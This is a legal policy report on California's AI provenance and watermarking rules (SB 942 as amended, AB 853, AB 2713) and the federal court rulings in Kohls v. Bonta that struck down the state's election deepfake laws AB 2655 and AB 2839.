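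SB 1000 also changed what happens when a licensee disables the marks. Once the provider knows, it has 72 hours to either end the licensee's access or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report which it did. If it does neither, or sends no report, the provider must tell the attorney general. The notice route can take up to seven days, compared with four under the 2024 act, but it lets a licensee correct a mistake. Providers have no duty to monitor their licensees.

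The Governor of California's announcement that day also listed a new law "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark". The description fits Wicks's AB 2713, which Newsom signed on the same date after the Assembly approved the final version 78–0. The bill is narrower than the announcement suggests because it applies only to large platforms, which AB 853 already barred from stripping provenance data from uploads. AB 2713 extends that rule to files that users download, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). It doesn't stop individuals from removing watermarks or companies from selling software that removes them.

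Wicks introduced AB 2713 because copyright owners feared that AB 853 would encourage piracy. AB 853 allowed platforms to meet their inspection duty by letting users download a file with its provenance data attached. Platforms that choose this method now offer the data alone, in a format that people cannot easily attach to something else. Otherwise, someone could take the record from a genuine news photograph and attach it to a fake.

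The act's duties now start on these dates:

| Who | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of generative AI | Add hidden marks and provide a free verification tool | August 2, 2026 (current rules since September 30, 2026) |
| Large online platforms | Detect, show and preserve provenance data | January 1, 2027 |
| Sites that host AI systems for download | Do not knowingly offer systems that fail to add marks | January 1, 2027 |
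| Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Embed hidden marks by default | January 1, 2028 |
| Makers of AI that is primarily assistive technology for disabled people | Same as other AI makers | January 1, 2029 |

Until 2029, a provider that falsely claims the exemption for assistive technology faces a penalty of $50,000 a day, ten times the usual amount.

### How well the marks survive

Opponents of both 2024 bills cited researchers at the University of Maryland who had broken every watermarking method then available. Cropping, resizing or screenshotting an image defeated some of them. The researchers had also added fake watermarks to real images so that a detector would label the images AI-generated.

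The trade groups had an interest in stressing these failures, but the Legislature's staff have reached similar conclusions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an April analysis of AB 2713, describes watermarking as still in its infancy. According to the committee, screenshots, file compression and ordinary editing software can remove a watermark fairly easily. People can also fake one by passing a real photograph through an AI system that adds the mark and changes nothing else. SB 1000 reduces that risk a little. Providers no longer have to mark an image that their system has changed only in minor ways, such as by cropping it or adjusting the color, though the bill doesn't forbid them to.

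There is less evidence on platforms. Meta promised in February 2024 to label images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads when it could detect standard signs that AI had made them. It did not promise to preserve the data, and labeling on this basis does not help when an image's marks are already gone. The committee gave no figures on how often marks survive an upload, and the state's ban on stripping them has not yet taken effect.

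Becker and Wicks both conceded that marks can fail, but Becker said they would still provide "a measure of protection against harm", and Wicks said they would make deception harder and riskier. The trade groups said that provenance tools mostly help people who are acting in good faith. That may be true, but it is a weaker objection to marking real photographs, since a photographer who wants people to believe a picture has a reason to keep its mark. Marks on AI-made content will probably be more useful for identifying casual fakes and images that have lost their context than for catching determined forgers.

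### One image under the old rules and the new

Suppose someone uses a generator with three million monthly users to make a realistic picture of a flooded street in Sacramento. She crops it on her phone and posts it on a large social media platform, which removes the attached metadata.

Under the act as signed in 2024, the company behind the generator would have offered her an optional visible label and added a hidden mark with the four required items. It would have had to make that mark as hard to remove as it could, whether or not the picture was later cropped. But the platform would have been free to delete the metadata, and a suspicious viewer would have had to guess which company's detection tool to try. The tool would probably have found nothing if the company had used only metadata, but it might still have identified the picture if the company had also put a watermark in the pixels.

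In December 2026 she isn't offered a label, and the hidden mark also records that the system created the picture. The rule on minor modifications doesn't help the company, because the system made the whole image and she did the cropping herself. The platform can strip the metadata until the end of the month. From January 1, 2027, it may not knowingly do so, and it must show viewers the provenance data it detects, so they won't need to guess which tool to use. If she posts a screenshot instead, the metadata is gone before the platform receives the file. Unless the platform can read a surviving watermark, the picture will appear without a warning. AB 3211 would have required the "unknown provenance" label in that case.

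Suppose the company adds no hidden marks for 30 days. Counting one violation a day, the penalty under both versions is 30 × $5,000, or $150,000, plus the other side's legal fees if the company loses. The act does not specify whether a second failure on the same days, such as having no working tool, would double the total. A large AI company could easily pay $150,000, but the penalty could ruin a developer with 3,000 users, who would have owed nothing under the 2024 act.

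## Election deepfakes and the Kohls v. Bonta rulings (AB 2655 and AB 2839)

Unlike SB 942, which requires hidden marks on AI-made media whatever its subject, Marc Berman's AB 2655 and Gail Pellerin's AB 2839 concerned only elections and applied to pictures and recordings that were deceptive and likely to do harm. AB 2839 took effect when Newsom signed both bills on September 17, 2024, and AB 2655 was to take effect on January 1, 2025. By the end of August 2025, one federal judge had ruled against both, relying on federal internet law for AB 2655 and mainly on the First Amendment for AB 2839.

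### What the two laws required

Both laws regulated "materially deceptive content", meaning audio or visual media digitally created or altered so that a reasonable person would wrongly take it for an authentic record. This included ordinary edits made without AI. The laws covered a fake of a candidate only if it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. A fake of an elections official or elected official had to be reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in an election's outcome, and AB 2839 applied the same test to fakes of voting machines, ballots and polling places.

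| | AB 2655 (Berman) | AB 2839 (Pellerin) |
|---|---|---|
| Who was bound | Online platforms with at least 1 million California users in the past 12 months | Any person, committee or other entity distributing an election ad or other election communication |
| Time window | Removal: from 120 days before an election through election day. Labels: from six months before. Both ran to 60 days afterward for some content, such as fakes of elections officials | From 120 days before an election to 60 days afterward, but no later than election day for fakes of candidates |
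| Deadlines | Answer a report within 36 hours; remove or label within 72 hours | None, because the ban applied to distribution itself |
| Mental state | Knowing that the content met the law's tests, or recklessly disregarding it | Distributing it knowingly and with malice |
| Parody | Exempt | Allowed only with a prescribed label |
| Who could sue | Candidates and officials who had reported the content, the attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys | Candidates, election officials, the government and anyone who received the content |
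| Remedies | Court orders | Court orders, damages and attorney's fees |

AB 2655 required platforms to give Californians an easy way to report content. According to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), a platform that removed a fake also had to remove identical or very similar copies once it found them or someone pointed them out. Platforms instead had to label fakes outside the removal window, and some in advertisements, with the statement "This [image, audio, or video] has been manipulated and is not authentic." Viewers had to be able to click the label for an explanation.

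AB 2839 treated some speakers more leniently. Candidates could distribute fakes of themselves if they labeled them, and broadcasters could also use a disclaimer. Broadcasters and websites did not have to pay damages, but an individual who merely republished a fake could be ordered to pay them.

### Berman's and Pellerin's reasons

Berman argued that deepfakes show people saying and doing things they never said or did, and that platforms had to restrict them before they deceived voters. Pellerin warned that voters would no longer know which images and recordings to trust. When Newsom signed her bill, fewer than 50 days before the general election, she said it was urgently needed.

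The legislative record for AB 2655 cited robocalls before New Hampshire's January 2024 primary that used a fake version of President Biden's voice to urge people not to vote. It also cited a 2023 Republican National Committee video that used AI to depict imagined disasters in a second Biden term. The video was a weaker example because its description disclosed that it was AI-generated and it presented its scenes as a possible future.

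### One parody under both laws

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", uploaded a mock campaign ad for Vice President Kamala Harris. An AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and a student of "the ultimate deep state puppet". Kohls put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk, who owns X, shared the video that day, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in such an ad "should be illegal".

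Berman introduced AB 2655 in February, before that exchange, though both sides have since linked the laws to it. According to Rumble and The Babylon Bee's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), the Legislature sped up AB 2655 after Newsom's complaint about the video. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that legislators working with Newsom's office replaced AB 2839's parody exemption with the label.

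If both laws had been in force when Kohls posted the video, 102 days before the November 5 election, AB 2839 would have applied to him directly. Even with the word "parody" in the title, he would have had to state on screen throughout the video that it "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", in type at least as large as the largest other text. Kohls said that a label that size would have covered the entire frame.

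Without the label, Harris or anyone else who received the video could have sued him, and he would have lost if a court found that it looked authentic and was likely to hurt her. The malice requirement would hardly have protected him. Malice here, as in defamation law, means knowing that something is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and a parodist knows that his footage is fake.

Under AB 2655, X would have had to act only after a Californian reported the video, and Kohls would have had no obligations. X would have had 36 hours to reply to the report. If it judged the video to be parody, it could have left the post up without a label. Otherwise, it would have had to remove the video within 72 hours, along with any copies it knew about, including Musk's. If Harris had filed the report and disagreed with X's decision, she could have asked a court to order removal. But the law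 gave Kohls no way to challenge a mistaken removal, so X would have had a legal reason to delete a doubtful post but none to keep it.

### October 2024: the first order against AB 2839

Kohls sued Attorney General Rob Bonta and Secretary of State Shirley Weber on the day Newsom signed the bills. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, in Sacramento, blocked most of AB 2839 on October 2 in his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

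California argued that AB 2839 restricted only knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm. It relied on *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court protected a man who had lied about winning a military medal. The Court also recognized in that case that the government can punish some harmful lies, such as impersonating an officer. Mendez replied that AB 2839 did not require actual harm, because a fake only had to be "reasonably likely" to hurt a candidate's prospects. He added that damage to "electoral integrity" was not among the legal harms recognized in *Alvarez*. For example, someone could say that AI-generated estimates of voter turnout undermined confidence in a result.

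He accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but he called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and found that the state had less restrictive ways to pursue that interest. Critics could answer a fake with true speech, and people whose reputations suffered could already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy.

Mendez also found that the parody label was compelled speech. A different federal judge later treated xAI's training-data summaries as probably commercial speech, but Kohls was not selling anything with his video. Mendez thought the label would fail even a less strict test because its size would obscure the joke.

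Mendez left one AB 2839 rule in force, although neither side had raised it. The rule required audio-only recordings to include a spoken disclosure at the beginning and end, and at two-minute intervals in between. He thought this reasonable on its face because it would not overwhelm the recording. California did not appeal the order.

### August 5, 2025: AB 2655 and Section 230

Plaintiffs who joined the litigation after October included X, the video platform Rumble, the satirical website The Babylon Bee, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who had wanted to repost the Harris video. On August 5, 2025, Mendez ruled from the bench that Section 230 preempted AB 2655, meaning the federal law overrode it.

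Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post, and bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with that protection. Both sides agreed that X and Rumble were online services and that AB 2655 dealt with their users' posts. They disagreed only about whether the law treated the platforms as publishers.

Mendez held that all three of AB 2655's main duties conflicted with Section 230 by treating platforms as publishers. He reasoned that removing a post is a publisher's decision, that adding a label resembles editing, and that the reporting duty depended on the other two. He also held that the reporting duty conflicted with a separate part of Section 230, which protects services that give people technical means to restrict objectionable material. Under AB 2655, a platform could face a lawsuit because the state objected to its reporting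 tool.

California disputes this in its opening brief on appeal, which X and Rumble quote. The state argues that a publisher chooses what to publish, whereas AB 2655 gives platforms "no editorial discretion" over content that meets the law's tests. But Section 230 protects a platform's choice to leave a post up, and a law that removes that choice interferes with it more than a law that only influences it. Platforms would also have to judge whether a video was parody or likely to hurt a candidate.

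The state has a stronger argument when it says that AB 2655 does not make platforms search constantly for forbidden material, since most duties began with a user's report. X points to the rule on copies, which required "state-of-the-art techniques", but that rule applied once a platform discovered a copy or someone alerted it. The plaintiffs' better answer is that Section 230 also covers decisions to remove content, whether or not the platform had to look for it.

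California's remaining argument is that platforms would be liable for breaking a state law, not for publishing. If that distinction were enough, a state could avoid Section 230 by writing any publishing duty into a statute. X notes that the Ninth Circuit has applied Section 230 to claims under other statutes, including California's Unfair Competition Law.

Legislators had known that AB 2655 might conflict with Section 230. Berman's original bill included a clause preserving platforms' rights under that law, but the March 2024 version dropped it. The Senate Judiciary Committee later warned that the bill would probably face a Section 230 challenge. The Assembly Elections Committee warned that the bill would be difficult to comply with because platforms would need to know who was running in small local races and what those candidates had really said. Mendez found that at least 866 people would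 count as candidates in the 2026 elections, and that the undefined term "elected official" might cover hundreds of thousands of people nationwide.

The signed *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, dated August 20, declares the law preempted as applied to X and Rumble and permanently bars Bonta and Weber from enforcing it against them. Mendez did not decide the First Amendment claims. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's page on the case incorrectly states that the court did not address AB 2655.

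The two officials then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any other provider covered by Section 230, and Mendez made that agreement an order on August 28. The *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) lists Facebook, Instagram and YouTube as examples. The agreement ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment. Candidates and local prosecutors could also sue under AB 2655, and neither order names them, but a platform could raise Section 230 as a defense.

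### August 29, 2025: AB 2839 and the First Amendment

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), his final ruling on Pellerin's AB 2839, Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California went further than in his 2024 order. Both sides agreed that strict scrutiny applied. He found that the law discriminated by viewpoint as well as by subject, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. For example, it could punish someone for a forged video of a candidate taking a bribe, but not for one of the same candidate rescuing a child.

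California compared AB 2839 to laws against defamation and fraud. But only the person whose reputation was harmed can sue for defamation, and fraud requires that someone relied on the lie. AB 2839 let almost any recipient of the deceptive content sue over harm that might never occur. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported the state, conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than laws against impersonation and the misuse of someone's likeness.

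#### Evidence of harm and narrower alternatives

Mendez again accepted that the state had a compelling interest, citing the New Hampshire robocalls and testimony from California's expert that political deepfakes can confuse voters and weaken their trust in elections. There was less evidence of how large these effects are. Rumble and The Babylon Bee quote the same expert as acknowledging that research on deepfakes' effects on viewers "is limited". Their own expert, Christopher Lucas, concluded that the effects on beliefs and trust were small or statistically insignificant compared with those of false text. The plaintiffs chose both passages to help their case.

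AB 2839 failed because the state had not shown that narrower measures would be inadequate. Mendez suggested that California could ban provably false statements about when, where or how to vote, or falsehoods that actually intimidate voters or interfere with voting. He also suggested limiting lawsuits to candidates who were harmed, funding public education or relying on fact-checking.

California's expert had testified that deepfakes spread too quickly for the government to counter. Mendez preferred the plaintiffs' evidence that platforms were already adopting tools such as Community Notes, which lets X users add context to posts. Adoption alone doesn't show that corrections reach most viewers before they vote, but the state had the burden of proof.

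#### Parody, vagueness and the audio rule

California argued that AB 2839 did not cover true parody, which does not claim to be an authentic record. The state had weakened that argument in 2024 by telling the court that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real. California also compared the parody label to campaign finance disclosures, which courts review less strictly. Mendez rejected the comparison and wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

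He also found the law too vague, because whether a video harms a candidate can depend on who watches it. A fake of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and anger other voters. When he asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, she took no position. This hurt the state's case, since the video was the reason for the lawsuit and the state had had almost a year to decide.

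California asked the judge to keep the parody label requirement by striking only the type-size rule. He declined, because the law would then require labels on satire but not on more harmful, serious fakes. For a similar reason, he also struck down the audio rule he had left in place in 2024. It was part of the section on candidates who portray themselves, and the state had not shown why their recordings in particular needed a warning.

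### The appeal

Bonta and Weber appealed to the Ninth Circuit on September 19, 2025, in *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta*, No. 25-6138. They filed their opening brief on January 12, 2026, and the plaintiffs answered on March 11. The appeal concerns only AB 2655, and the state is not asking the court to revive AB 2839. Both answering briefs list only questions about AB 2655 and quote the state as saying that the Section 230 dispute is solely about whether that law treats platforms as publishers.

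Several groups filed briefs supporting the plaintiffs in March. NetChoice, a technology trade association, warned that platforms facing takedown demands remove too much lawful speech. The Washington Legal Foundation and two other groups argued that AB 2655 would fail under the First Amendment even if Section 230 did not apply (WLF, *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta*, 2026). The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also backed the plaintiffs, as did two press-freedom groups, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press and the First Amendment Coalition, in their *Amici Curiae Brief of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (2026).

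No decision had been reported by early December 2026. If California wins on Section 230, it will still have to defend AB 2655 under the First Amendment. Rumble and The Babylon Bee have asked the Ninth Circuit to decide the First Amendment question too, and they say the state conceded in the trial court that strict scrutiny applies. AB 2655 would be easier to defend than AB 2839 in some respects, since it exempts parody completely and doesn't allow damages, but it has the same one-sided test for fakes of candidates.

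The ruling could also affect AB 853, which requires platforms to show users provenance data starting in January 2027. If the Ninth Circuit agrees that adding a label is a form of editing, platforms may also use Section 230 to challenge that requirement.

### What applied in the 2026 midterms

Mendez held AB 2839 unconstitutional in its entirety, but his final injunction protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert from enforcement by Bonta and Weber. It does not mention private lawsuits. In theory, then, anyone else who distributed a damaging deepfake of a candidate in the 120 days before the November 2026 election could still have been sued, though the plaintiff would have had to persuade another judge to disagree with Mendez.

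Campaigns had a clearer obligation under AB 2355, a 2024 law that requires them to disclose when AI has generated or substantially altered a political ad. The state's Fair Political Practices Commission enforces it. Kohls did not challenge this law, which does not apply to satirists working independently of a campaign.

An earlier law by Berman, AB 730 of 2019, also covered the midterms because a bill he carried in 2022 extended it through the end of 2026. It prohibits distributing deceptive recordings or images of a candidate in the 60 days before an election, if the distributor acts with actual malice and intends to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. Distributors avoid liability if they disclose that the material is manipulated, and parody is exempt. Only the candidate shown can sue, which is one of the limits Mendez suggested for AB 2839.
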